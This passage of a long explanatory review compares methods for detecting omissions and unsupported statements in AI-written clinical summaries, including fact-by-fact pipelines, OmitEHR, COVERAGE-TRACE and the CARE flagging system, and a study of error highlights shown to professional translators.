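The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline at a tenth of the price, but it flags only that something may be wrong, and the reviewer has to find out what. The pipeline lists the missing items, which is what a "missing" category needs. For the single prompt to help more, reviewers would have to find the missing fact in over two-thirds of the notes it flags, assuming they restore every fact the pipeline correctly lists. Nobody has tested either method on reviewers, although clinicians have tried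 omission flags from a different system, CARE.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting added or altered facts, because an invented symptom doesn't remove anything from its list. It therefore needs a conventional judge alongside it. Nor can it detect missing inputs, because its list comes from the transcript. If nobody took or mentioned the patient's blood pressure, the list has no entry for it.

The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because the team built both by listing facts from transcripts. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-by-fact method with entirely different prompts did about as well in paired discrimination. They also asked a physician to judge ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The physician sided with the pipeline all ten times, but ten notes is a small sample and the physician was a co-author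 of the study.

A trial on real AI output is more informative. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that a panel of models had verified. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the notes the panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with an omission and 44% of the cleared ones. Real notes leave out more than one fact, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed, but flagging nearly half of the cleared notes is still impractical. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with an omission and 5% of the cleared ones. The team didn't reset the pipeline's threshold, so it has no comparable result. The pipeline's flags were often specific. Of the 45 notes with a verified omission that it flagged, 34 had a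 flag that an automatic text match linked to the same fact the panel had named.

### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from the note but the fact appears elsewhere in it. Suppose a doctor presses below a patient's right ribs and the patient winces on breathing in, a sign of an inflamed gallbladder. If the note records this finding under "Assessment", where it supports the diagnosis, but not under "Examination", the examination section looks normal even though the diagnosis depends on an abnormal finding.

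The benchmark has 57 such omissions. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The single prompt flagged 53% of omissions when every trace of the fact was gone and 28% when a fragment survived. A bigger reasoning budget didn't improve detection of the restated facts either.

A fact-by-fact check fails here because it tests whether the note contains the fact, and these notes do. One could argue that they omit nothing, so the methods are right not to flag them. Without these 57 notes, detection rises to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

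Fox and colleagues disagree, because in about 90% of such pairs the surviving statement was under a different heading from the one they removed. Someone who reads the whole note will probably find the fact, but a pharmacist who looks only at the allergy list will miss an allergy that appears in the last paragraph of the plan. It seems best to treat this as a misplaced fact rather than an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, checking each section separately, for example to see whether the examination section contains the examination finding.

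### Learning from what clinicians usually include

The pipeline relies on a language model to decide which facts are important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learned this from clinicians' choices. They used records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician-written summary. A language model labelled whether the summaries reflected each of 2.9 million sentences in the records. The team then trained a much smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would cover.

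When an AI writes the summary of a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences in the record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each of them, and OmitEHR lists the ones that are missing as candidate omissions. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. Using a language model to rate every sentence instead costs about six times as much.

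Two clinicians reviewed the ten candidate omissions that OmitEHR ranked highest for each of 25 AI-written summaries. They also reviewed the top ten from a pipeline that differed only in using a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate importance. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for the other pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 for OmitEHR and 0.7 for the other pipeline. OmitEHR's flag precision was therefore 56% when one clinician's confirmation was enough and 28% when both had to confirm.

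In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, which is promising. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might rate importance better. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR and GPT-5-mini did not differ significantly at identifying what the summary covered. Flag recall is also unknown, because nobody read the full records to count the omissions that neither system listed. OmitEHR also learns the habits of the people who wrote the summaries it was trained on. If doctors in a hospital rarely mention how a patient will cope at home, OmitEHR will tend to rank that information low.

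### Changing the source to test the summary

OmitEHR still asks a language model whether the summary covers a sentence. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, replace that question with a measurement. They take one fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", and change it to "nearly two thirds". The summary stays the same. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source, and the method takes the difference:

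Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary includes "nearly three quarters", it is less probable given the altered source, so Δ is large. If it has only "a large share" of schools, the alteration barely changes ℓ, and Δ is close to zero. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three alterations makes the result more stable.

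The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary stated a chosen fact and the other omitted it. For four open models, there was a 76% to 83% chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission got a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it, versus 64% for the best method that only compared texts.

Much of that signal seems to come from wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source changes no fact, but it can also make a summary containing "simple" less probable. When the team subtracted the effect of such rewording, the figure fell to about 59% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. COVERAGE-TRACE also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold, and a supplied list of facts to test. Karkehabadi and colleagues haven't tried it on clinical notes or compared it with Fox's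 fact-by-fact check. For now, asking a strong model whether the note contains a given fact looks like the better option.

### Who decides which omissions matter

All these methods need someone to decide which facts belong in the text. Fox and colleagues first let two leading models grade the importance of the same 171 details without written guidance. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, which sounds reasonable. But when most details get one of two grades, graders often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

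κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreement was also lopsided, as one model graded "critical" 37 of the 52 details that the other graded "supporting".

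The team then wrote a rubric with a fixed order of questions. A fact is critical if the error would plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. A fact is supporting if the error only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details.

The rubric probably explains much of the improvement in agreement, but the models and the details also changed, so the comparison isn't clean. On a set-up closer to the original one, kappa was still between 0.50 and 0.56. Agreement also doesn't mean the grades are right. The rubric made them more severe, and one model's share of "critical" grades rose from 51% to 64%. The physician on the team graded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, without seeing the pipeline's grades, and rated only one as critical.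 After reconsidering them with more context, the physician accepted six. All ten seemed clinically relevant, so the flags had some value, but reviewers who see "critical" on routine details may stop taking the word seriously.

Clinicians disagree with each other too. The two reviewers in the OmitEHR study gave the same verdict on 72% of OmitEHR's candidates (kappa 0.43) and 74% of the other pipeline's (kappa 0.18). The second kappa is much lower because the clinicians rejected most of that pipeline's candidates, which makes agreement by chance more likely. For both systems, they usually rejected a candidate because it was unimportant, and less often because the summary already covered it.

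The cut-off has a large effect on which notes are flagged. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing "supporting" facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the notes with an omission instead of 25%. But it also flagged 36% of the complete notes instead of 3%, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. The right cut-off depends on who will use the note. A surgeon taking over a patient's care needs different details from the patient's long-time family doctor. A hospital that buys an omission checker should therefore ask to see its rubric, have its own clinicians grade a sample of the flags, and set the threshold on its own notes.

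## Flags for unsupported and omitted content in medical summaries: the CARE system

A hospital that sets its own flagging threshold has to balance missed errors against the time reviewers spend on flags. CARE, a system from Stanford and Google DeepMind, lets the hospital choose an acceptable rate of missed errors, then calculates the thresholds from it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,123 documents of five kinds, from chest X-ray reports to notes from entire hospital stays, and then tried it with three clinicians.

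CARE leaves the AI's summary as it is and adds flags in two colours. A red flag marks a summary sentence that the source may not support. A blue flag marks a source sentence, such as a line of the consultation transcript, that looks important and is probably missing from the summary. This resembles the two-colour version of the Accenture scheme. Like Fox and colleagues' pipeline, CARE can't detect missing inputs.

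### From labels to flags

CARE works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 labels the errors in a calibration set, a collection of past documents with AI-written summaries. It records whether the source supports each summary sentence, whether each source sentence is important, and whether the summary covers it. To decide what is important, it goes by a summary that a person wrote of the same source. An important sentence that the AI's summary doesn't cover counts as a true omission.
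2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the judge and scores the same sentences without seeing the human summary. It grades each one five times on a three-step scale. For support, the grades are supported (1), partial (0.5) and unsupported (0), so three votes for "supported" and two for "partial" give a score of 0.8. Source sentences get one score for importance and one for non-coverage, which is high if the content seems to be missing.
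3. Software compares the scores with the labels and chooses the thresholds.
4. For each new document, the judge scores every sentence and the software applies the thresholds.

The new patient has no human summary yet, so in step 4 the judge has to guess what a clinician would have included. The flagging rules are:

Red flag: support ≤ λ

Blue flag: importance ≥ τ and non-coverage ≥ γ

### Setting the threshold for red flags

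To set λ, the hospital first chooses a target α, the share of summaries in which it will tolerate an unsupported sentence without a flag. The main tests use 15%. A summary is a "miss" if it contains at least one such sentence. Raising λ adds flags and can only reduce the number of misses. CARE takes the lowest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration documents and R(λ) is the share of them that are misses. With 100 documents and a target of 15%, up to 14 can be misses, because (14 + 1)/101 is 14.9% and (15 + 1)/101 is 15.8%.

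The extra 1 stands for the next patient's summary, which nobody has labelled. If it comes from the same kind of patient and the same AI as the 100 labelled summaries, then when all 101 are shuffled together it is equally likely to be any of them, and its chance of being a miss is the share of misses among them. Nobody knows whether the new summary is a miss, so the formula uses the worst case and counts it as one. If the share is still at most 15%, so is the new summary's chance of being a miss.

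Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). In one of their examples, a model marks the pixels that belong to a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous) in images from inside the gut. They set a target of missing 10% of those pixels on average and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%. They also proved that the method can fail almost completely if adding flags sometimes increases the loss.

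This argument holds even if the judge is poor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that such methods control the error "regardless of the quality of the initial model fit". A judge that gave random scores could also meet the target, but only by flagging most of the text. CARE's average miss rates stayed within 15% on all five kinds of document, which mainly confirms that the team applied the method correctly. To assess the judge itself, one has to look at how many flags it needs to meet the target.

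### Why the omission thresholds have to be set together

CARE limits the average share of omissions that it leaves unflagged. If a record has 20 omissions and 19 get a flag, the loss is 5%, whereas the rule for red flags would count the whole document as a miss. Long records can have dozens of omissions, so a stricter rule would require flags on nearly everything.

A source sentence gets a blue flag only if it passes both the importance test and the coverage test. An omission can therefore go unflagged because the judge underrates its importance or wrongly thinks the summary covers it. Suppose a hospital sets the importance threshold without accounting for the coverage test, so that 88 of 100 omissions pass. If the coverage test then wrongly removes a third of those 88, only 59 omissions are flagged, and the miss rate rises from 12% to 41%. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold this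 way, an average of 18.8% to 49.8% of omissions went unflagged, depending on the kind of document.

Dropping the coverage test is safe but wasteful, because the reviewer then has to read every important sentence, including those the summary already covers. On consultations, this nearly doubles the share of source sentences flagged blue, from 29% to 57%.

CARE sets both thresholds at once by choosing among 441 pairs of values. With so many candidates, some will meet the target on the calibration documents by luck. To guard against this, CARE uses a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021). Before looking at the data, the team puts the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the pair that flags everything. The software then tests each pair in turn, checking whether the data are strong enough to rule out a true miss rate above 15%, and stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed,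 it uses the one with the fewest flags. There is at most a 5% chance that this pair's true miss rate is above 15%.

The cautious procedure flags more source sentences than the riskier search. On consultations, it flags 15.2 per document instead of 9.6, but on long documents it flags only 8% or 9% more. It also needs at least 19 calibration documents. With fewer, it can't certify any pair, and CARE flags the entire source.

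### Document 73

In document 73, one of the consultations, a 58-year-old man with heart failure sees his doctor after an emergency visit. He had become short of breath while playing tennis on a hot day. The doctor examines him and prescribes two medicines. For consultations, λ is 0.70, τ is 0.15 and γ is 0.05.

The AI's summary has 33 sentences, and CARE put red flags on six. GPT-5 labeled two of these unsupported. One is an instruction to the patient to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, which the doctor never asked him to do (support score 0.10). The other describes the nurse reviewing his medicines and explaining how to take them, although the doctor said only that the nurse would come in and see him (0.50). The remaining four flags count as false alarms, so flag precision is 33%.

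At least two of the false alarms look like mistakes in the labels. The sentence with the lowest score, 0.00, is an instruction for the patient to schedule a follow-up appointment, but the doctor doesn't seem to mention one. Another, about him reporting any concerns to the physician, is much like the blood pressure sentence that GPT-5 labelled unsupported. If a clinician agreed, precision would be 67%, and the cheap judge would have done better on these two sentences than GPT-5, which supplied the labels.

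The conversation has 38 turns. CARE put blue flags on six, including both of the true omissions. Five of the 38 show how the two tests work:

| Content of the turn | Importance | Non-coverage | Blue flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor greets the patient | 0.00 | 1.00 | No, missing but unimportant |
| His blood pressure is a little high | 1.00 | 0.00 | No, important but covered |
| He has no vision problems after his cataract operation | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes, true omission |
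| He is doing well after the eye and skin operations | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes, true omission |
| He felt dizzy about six hours after getting home | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes, false alarm |

The false alarm is still of some use, because the summary mentions the dizziness but leaves out the six-hour delay. GPT-5's labels have no category for partial coverage. The two true omissions don't seem urgent, but CARE gives them the same weight as a missing allergy because its formula doesn't account for harm. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could include severity weights, but their datasets had no clinically validated ones.

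### How much the reviewer has to read

Document 73 is short. The results for all five kinds of document, at a target of 15%, show how the workload grows with length:

| Source | Summary sentences with a red flag | Unsupported sentences caught | Source sentences with a blue flag | Omissions caught | Documents with an unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.2 (24%) | 83% | 2.1 (26%) | 90% | 3% |
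| Consultations | 3.7 (14%) | 88% | 15.2 (29%) | 89% | 12% |
| Hospital stays | 2.3 (14%) | 86% | 71.4 (62%) | 90% | 63% |
| Research articles | 1.0 (8%) | 86% | 122.4 (72%) | 92% | 56% |
| Full sets of hospital notes | 8.1 (23%) | 95% | 235.8 (66%) | 91% | 94% |

"Caught" here means only that CARE put a flag on the error.

CARE puts red flags on 8% to 24% of summary sentences, usually fewer than four per document, which looks manageable. Some earlier methods instead withheld whole summaries when they were doubtful, and would have to reject 28% to 84% of summaries to meet the same target.

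These summaries all came from Llama 3.3, an older open model. In summaries of consultations and hospital stays, CARE flagged about 14% of Llama's sentences but 37% to 62% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The judge seems to have rated more of their sentences as only partly supported. The 8% to 24% range may therefore not hold for a hospital that uses a recent model.

Blue flags are a much bigger burden, because CARE puts them on 62% to 72% of the sentences in long sources. In hospital records, it flags 62% of the sentences and catches 90% of the omissions, while flagging the same number at random would catch 62%. Most of the flags are still false alarms. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labelled 15% of source sentences as true omissions. If that share is typical, about 16 of the 71 flags on an average record mark true omissions.

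Bedi and colleagues argue that the flags still give structure to a review that would otherwise mean reading everything. They do, but a reviewer who has to read two-thirds of a record in isolated sentences may prefer to read the whole thing.

A hospital can cut the workload by accepting more missed omissions. On hospital stays, the team tried thresholds that balance recall and precision without a set target. These flagged only 30 sentences per record and caught 59% of the omissions. CARE flagged 41 more sentences per record and caught another 31% of the omissions, so each additional flag caught, on average, less than half as many omissions as each of the first 30.

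Labeling more documents also reduces the number of flags. With 25 calibration documents, CARE had to flag 99 sentences per hospital stay to ensure it met its target, and with 100 it flagged 79. Calibrating on 100 of these records costs about $12 in model fees, which is little compared with the cost of a clinician's time. After that, each new document costs between 0.3 and 87 cents, most of it for scoring importance on long sources.

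OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CARE, checks a fixed number of sentences, which the hospital can change. This makes the workload predictable but leaves the miss rate unknown, whereas CARE limits the miss rate and lets the workload grow. A fixed workload seems more realistic for a busy ward, where reviewers have limited time for each summary. CARE's approach makes more sense if the hospital has a firm safety requirement and can pay for the extra reading.

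### What the guarantee covers

CARE's guarantee holds on average across documents, and it can do much worse on individual ones. On the full sets of hospital notes, CARE flags 91% of the omissions, but 94% of the documents still have at least one unflagged omission. On consultations, it misses an average of 5.7% of a document's omissions, but in the worst 1% of documents it misses all of them. The method does not prevent these failures from clustering among the most complicated patients.

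Documents without errors also help CARE meet the target, because they contain nothing to miss. If only 30 of 100 summaries contain an unsupported sentence, a 15% target lets CARE fail on about half of those 30. In the chest X-ray results, few reports had any omissions, so a version without the coverage test left an average of only 7.6% of omissions unflagged per report, well within the target, even though it caught just 67% of all omissions.

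The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels, which agreed less with clinicians' labels on summary sentences that the source doesn't support. For those sentences, the F1 score between GPT-5 and clinicians was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.44 to 0.80 between two clinicians. On consultations, GPT-5 found only about half of the sentences that clinicians considered unsupported. The F1 score for supported sentences was 0.97, but a high score was easy to get because about 95% of the sentences were supported.

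If GPT-5 overlooks an error during calibration, the threshold may be set too loosely to flag similar errors. To test how much this matters, the team applied CARE's thresholds to 15 consultations that two clinicians had labelled. One of the 15 summaries had an unflagged unsupported sentence according to GPT-5's labels, but three or four did according to the clinicians' labels, which is above the target. Across 46 documents of three kinds, the miss rate by the clinicians' labels was 9% to 11%, which is within the target. These samples are small, and most of the documents had also been used to set the thresholds. A hospital would do better to have its own clinicians label the calibration set, as Bedi and colleagues also recommend where possible.

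New documents must also resemble the calibration set, though CARE still worked fairly well when the team deliberately broke this rule. Omission thresholds set on one kind of document met the target on another in 19 of 20 combinations, and the miss rate in the remaining one was 15.5%. The cautious procedure for blue flags leaves a margin that absorbs some of the difference, but red flags have a smaller margin. When the team set λ on the shorter sets of hospital notes and applied it to the longer ones, the miss rate rose to 17.5%.

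Similar methods have been less robust in other studies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a filter that deletes doubtful claims from AI answers. Its guarantee didn't hold when the calibration data differed from the real questions or when the team added distracting material. Strict targets also left some answers empty, which the usual measure counts as free of errors. CARE deletes nothing, so a strict target adds reading time instead of removing content. Recalibrating on data from the new setting can restore a guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that this worked in a test of AI-written citations, but "at a higher review budget".

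Even a perfect guarantee would only limit how many errors go unflagged. Reviewers could still ignore a flag or respond to it badly, so the flags' effect on which errors reviewers catch needs a separate test.

### What three clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues report that CARE's flags raised clinicians' detection of omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays. The team randomly assigned each document to a review with flags (37 reviews) or without (38). The clinicians highlighted source sentences that they considered important and missing from the summary, then edited it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites the 50.4% for reviews without flags as an optimistic upper bound on what people find unaided.

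The 79.0% counts an omission as caught if the clinician highlighted it or if CARE flagged it, whether or not the clinician took any notice of the flag. The flags alone covered 56.7%. By this measure, a reviewer who left the room would have beaten the clinicians who worked without flags. The paper's appendix gives the breakdown:

| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
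| Clinician highlighted it or CARE flagged it | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| CARE flagged it | (no flags) | 56.7% |
| Clinician highlighted it | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Clinician highlighted it and CARE didn't flag it | (no flags) | 22.3% |

The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, to 60.3%. If the flags had no effect, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The test was one-sided, so it did not check whether flags make detection worse. One clinician's rate barely changed (70% to 71%), while the other two improved by 13 points each, from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%.

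This measure may underrate CARE, because a clinician who agreed with a blue flag had little reason to highlight the same sentence again, and the study didn't record whether clinicians accepted each flag. Clinicians probably noticed between 60.3% and 79.0% of the omissions.

The breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how many unflagged omissions the clinicians found. CARE left 43.3% of the omissions unflagged, and the clinicians highlighted 22.3% of all omissions without its help. They therefore found about 51% of the unflagged ones, almost the same as the 50.4% they found in reviews without flags. In the formula from the first section, b barely changed, while a, the share of flagged omissions they highlighted, was about 67%.

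This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that the clinicians neglected unflagged text. But the percentages are averages over reviews, so the calculation is approximate, and the omissions that CARE left unflagged may have been easier or harder to find than those it flagged. The three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, so they may have known how much CARE misses and read the unflagged text more carefully than ordinary staff would.

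Only 17.7% of the blue flags marked a true omission according to the answer key, or about 4 of the 25 in an average review. The clinicians' own highlights did no better, at 15.2%. The key may be flawed, since experts agreed with it so rarely and it counts information as important only if one person included it in one summary. The clinicians highlighted 52% of the flagged sentences, so they judged about half of the flags correct, though the flags may have influenced them. Similarly, at least one clinician confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates.

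The red flags had no clear effect on editing. Clinicians removed or rewrote more of the unsupported sentences in reviews with flags (56%) than in reviews without (47%). The flags don't explain this difference, because clinicians edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates (51% and 58%).

The flags don't appear to have improved the final summaries either. In the 70 edited summaries that GPT-5 labelled, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. No clinician scored the final texts. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. In a survey, the three clinicians rated the red flags 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and the blue flags 3.5. One of them rewrote most summaries from scratch and so used the flags less.

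The study used flags from an earlier version of CARE, which produced about 25 blue flags per review. On the same mix of documents, the current thresholds would produce about 47. These would cover roughly 90% of the omissions instead of 57%, but nobody has tested whether clinicians would read that many flags.

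## Error highlights for professional translators

CARE's red flags had no clear effect on what the clinicians edited, perhaps because too many flags were false alarms. One way to test that explanation is to give some reviewers nearly perfect flags. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with professional post-editors, translators who correct machine translations.

The study covered 64 English documents, a mix of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, which an open translation model called NLLB had translated into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 professionals in the study, 24 did the main task, 12 for each language. Six helped make the near-ideal highlights, and the remaining 12 judged a sample of the results.

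The 24 translators first practised on a few documents, and the team used their speed to form balanced groups. In each language, one fast, one average and one slow translator worked without highlights, and three similar trios each saw a different kind of highlight. Everyone then corrected the same 325 short segments. Afterwards, they all edited a few more documents without highlights.

### Three ways to make a highlight

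The team based the near-ideal highlights on corrections that three other translators in each language had already made to the same texts. It highlighted a word as a minor error if two of the three had changed it, and as a major error if all three had.

The second kind came from XCOMET-XXL, a widely used error detector that its developers trained on translations in which people had marked the mistakes.

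The third kind of highlight used the translation model's own uncertainty. The team ran NLLB ten times with random parts of the network switched off and recorded each word's probability in each run. They highlighted words whose probability varied a lot between runs, since a steady probability meant the model had a stable basis for choosing the word. They set the cut-offs so that this method highlighted about as many words as the trained detector.

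Before the main task, the team compared both automatic methods with the near-ideal highlights using average precision, which is close to 1 if a method ranks the words that people changed above the words they left alone. The uncertainty method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, and the trained detector scored 0.16 and 0.19. Raw word probabilities, the simplest signal, scored only about 0.1. These scores are low, but even the individual translators behind the near-ideal highlights averaged only about 0.54 against their own consensus. Professionals often disagree about what needs changing, which limits how accurate any highlight can be.

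### Finding errors or prompting edits

If translators change many highlighted words, the highlights may mark real errors, or the translators may feel they ought to change whatever is highlighted. To separate these effects, Sarti and colleagues took the edits of translators who saw no highlights and checked them against the words each set of highlights would have marked. If these translators had also changed those words, the words probably needed changing. Any difference between their edits and those of translators who saw the highlights is an estimate of the effect of showing the highlights.

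Take the near-ideal highlights in Italian, which covered 15% of the characters. Translators who saw them edited 37% of the highlighted characters. The paper also gives the ratio

Λ = P(edit | highlighted) / P(edit | not highlighted)

which was 4.62, so they edited 0.37 / 4.62, or 8%, of the rest. Translators who saw no highlights edited 18% of the same "highlighted" characters, with a ratio of 6.00, so they edited 3% of the rest.

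In a text of 1,000 characters, 150 would be highlighted. With the highlights on screen, translators would change about 55 of those 150 and 68 of the other 850. Without them, they would change 27 and about 26. The same calculation for every row gives:

| Highlights | Highlighted text: edits with highlights shown | Same text: edits without | Other text: edits with highlights shown | Other text: edits without |
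|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, near-ideal | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, near-ideal | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

All three kinds of highlight marked text that needed editing. Translators who never saw the highlights were 1.8 to 6 times as likely to edit the highlighted text as the rest, compared with about 1.2 times for highlights placed at random.

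Overall, Italian translators who saw highlights edited between two and three times as much as those who didn't. Showing the highlights roughly doubled the editing of highlighted text, so about half of those edits would probably not have happened otherwise. Editing of the remaining text rose by an even larger proportion, which a simple urge to change coloured words can't explain. The highlights may have made these translators suspicious of the whole text, or the translators in the groups with highlights may just edit more.

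Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less than those without. They changed highlighted text about as often as the other group did, but changed the rest much less, as would be expected if they assumed unmarked text was safe.

The Dutch result depends heavily on one person, though. A breakdown by speed shows that the three Dutch translators without highlights edited 2%, 19% and 10% of the biomedical text, and 7%, 32% and 18% of the social media posts. Without the second translator, the averages are 6% and 12.5%. The Dutch groups with highlights averaged 8% to 9% and 10% to 13%, so the drop in editing disappears.

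The rise in editing is better supported for Italian. On both kinds of text, each of the three Italian translators without highlights edited less than the average of every group with highlights, though three people is a small sample.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain why the two languages differ. That's possible, but one unusual Dutch translator accounts for much of the difference. Comparing each translator's editing with and without highlights would be more convincing than comparing different translators. The last stage of the study produced data for this, but the paper reports that comparison only for speed.

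### Speed

No kind of highlight made translators reliably faster. Those who were faster than others in the practice round stayed faster, regardless of the highlighting.

The change in speed depended on the kind of text. Two-thirds of the translators with highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts than they did later without highlights, some taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds worked faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a clumsy phrase in a Reddit comment in seconds. However, the last stage used different documents, so the highlights may not account for all of the change.

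The paper is unclear about whether highlights made the Italian translators faster or slower. It says that highlights increased their editing speed, but its statistical model predicts editing time, and the extra effect of highlights for Italian is positive, which suggests slower work. That would fit with how much more they edited.

### Planted errors and the finished translations

Before making the highlights, the team planted 13 serious errors in each language, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a reversed verb. Six new translators per language also marked the errors that remained in 148 segments after editing. The table shows both results, with the last two columns giving the average number of major errors left per translator:

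| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (none) | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Near-ideal | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

The unedited machine translations had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights corrected "16–20%" more of the planted errors. The table shows that these are percentage points, and the relative increase was 36% to 43%.

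The gain is also fragile because it depends partly on three of the 13 errors, which were wrong acronyms in a single document. None of the six translators without highlights fixed any of them, while those with highlights fixed between 25% and 58%, depending on the error and the kind of highlight. Without these three errors, the gain shrinks to between 8 and 13 points. The comparison had six people per condition, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

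Highlights didn't help translators catch one of the most dangerous errors. The team had deleted the negation from a medical finding, changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Half of the translators without highlights corrected it, as did half of those with the trained detector's highlights, but only a third of those with the other two kinds did. Both automatic methods had highlighted something there in both languages, but a missing "no" is a small omission, and the highlighted words around it look fine.

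Highlights did not consistently reduce errors in the finished translations. In Italian, translators with near-ideal highlights left 6 major errors, compared with 19 for those without highlights, but in Dutch, translators with near-ideal highlights left more than those without. Uncertainty highlights showed the reverse pattern, with the best result in Dutch and the worst in Italian. In Italian, translators who used either automatic method left more major errors than those without highlights, even though they edited far more.

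The Italian translators' versions made with uncertainty highlights had more major accuracy errors than the raw machine translation, 30 compared with 26. Either the translators introduced some of these errors, or the judges were inconsistent across versions. The judges also gave each segment an overall score out of 100. Post-editing raised these scores a lot in every condition, and the highlights made little visible difference.

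### The translators' opinion

The translators mostly disliked the highlights. Of the 18 who saw them, two agreed that the highlights were useful, three agreed that the highlights helped find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one agreed that the highlights had influenced their editing choices. One translator described them as "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some translators noticed that the highlights had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence.

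The translators didn't know which kind of highlight they had, and they hardly noticed the difference in quality between the kinds. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of both the near-ideal and the uncertainty highlights at 2.8 on average, and the trained detector's at 2.3. For usefulness, they gave the near-ideal highlights an average of 2.0, lower than the 2.7 they gave the uncertainty highlights.

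Sarti and colleagues see a gap between the measured benefit of highlights and how translators perceive it. This is unsurprising, because a translator who fixes a highlighted acronym can't know whether they would have missed it without the highlight. False alarms, however, are obvious, and they far outnumbered the planted errors.

But the translators may have been partly right. They judged the highlights over a whole job, where the highlights saved no time and didn't reliably reduce the remaining errors. The measured benefit was for 13 planted errors. Users' opinions can also be too favourable, as they were of CARE's red flags. Even if users already have a firm opinion of the highlights, a team that wants to know whether they work should plant errors and count how many its users catch.

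### Why near-ideal highlights did little better

Apart from the Italian error counts, near-ideal highlights did about as well as automatic ones. The most obvious reason is that the near-ideal highlights marked only what at least two of three translators had changed, so they missed errors that most of the translators had missed. In Italian, they covered only five of the 13 planted errors, because no more than one translator had changed each of the other eight.

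They also marked matters of taste. NLLB translated "jump through extra hoops", from an English post about installing Google Maps, into Italian as making "an extra jump". One translator, who saw no highlights, changed this to "an extra step", and another, who saw uncertainty highlights, used an Italian idiom about somersaults. Both improved the sentence, but a third translator might have left it alone. Translators who never saw the near-ideal highlights changed only 18% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 28% in Dutch. These figures somewhat understate how often they edited highlighted words, because fixing a word's ending changes only a few of its characters, but translators may still have disagreed a lot about what to change.

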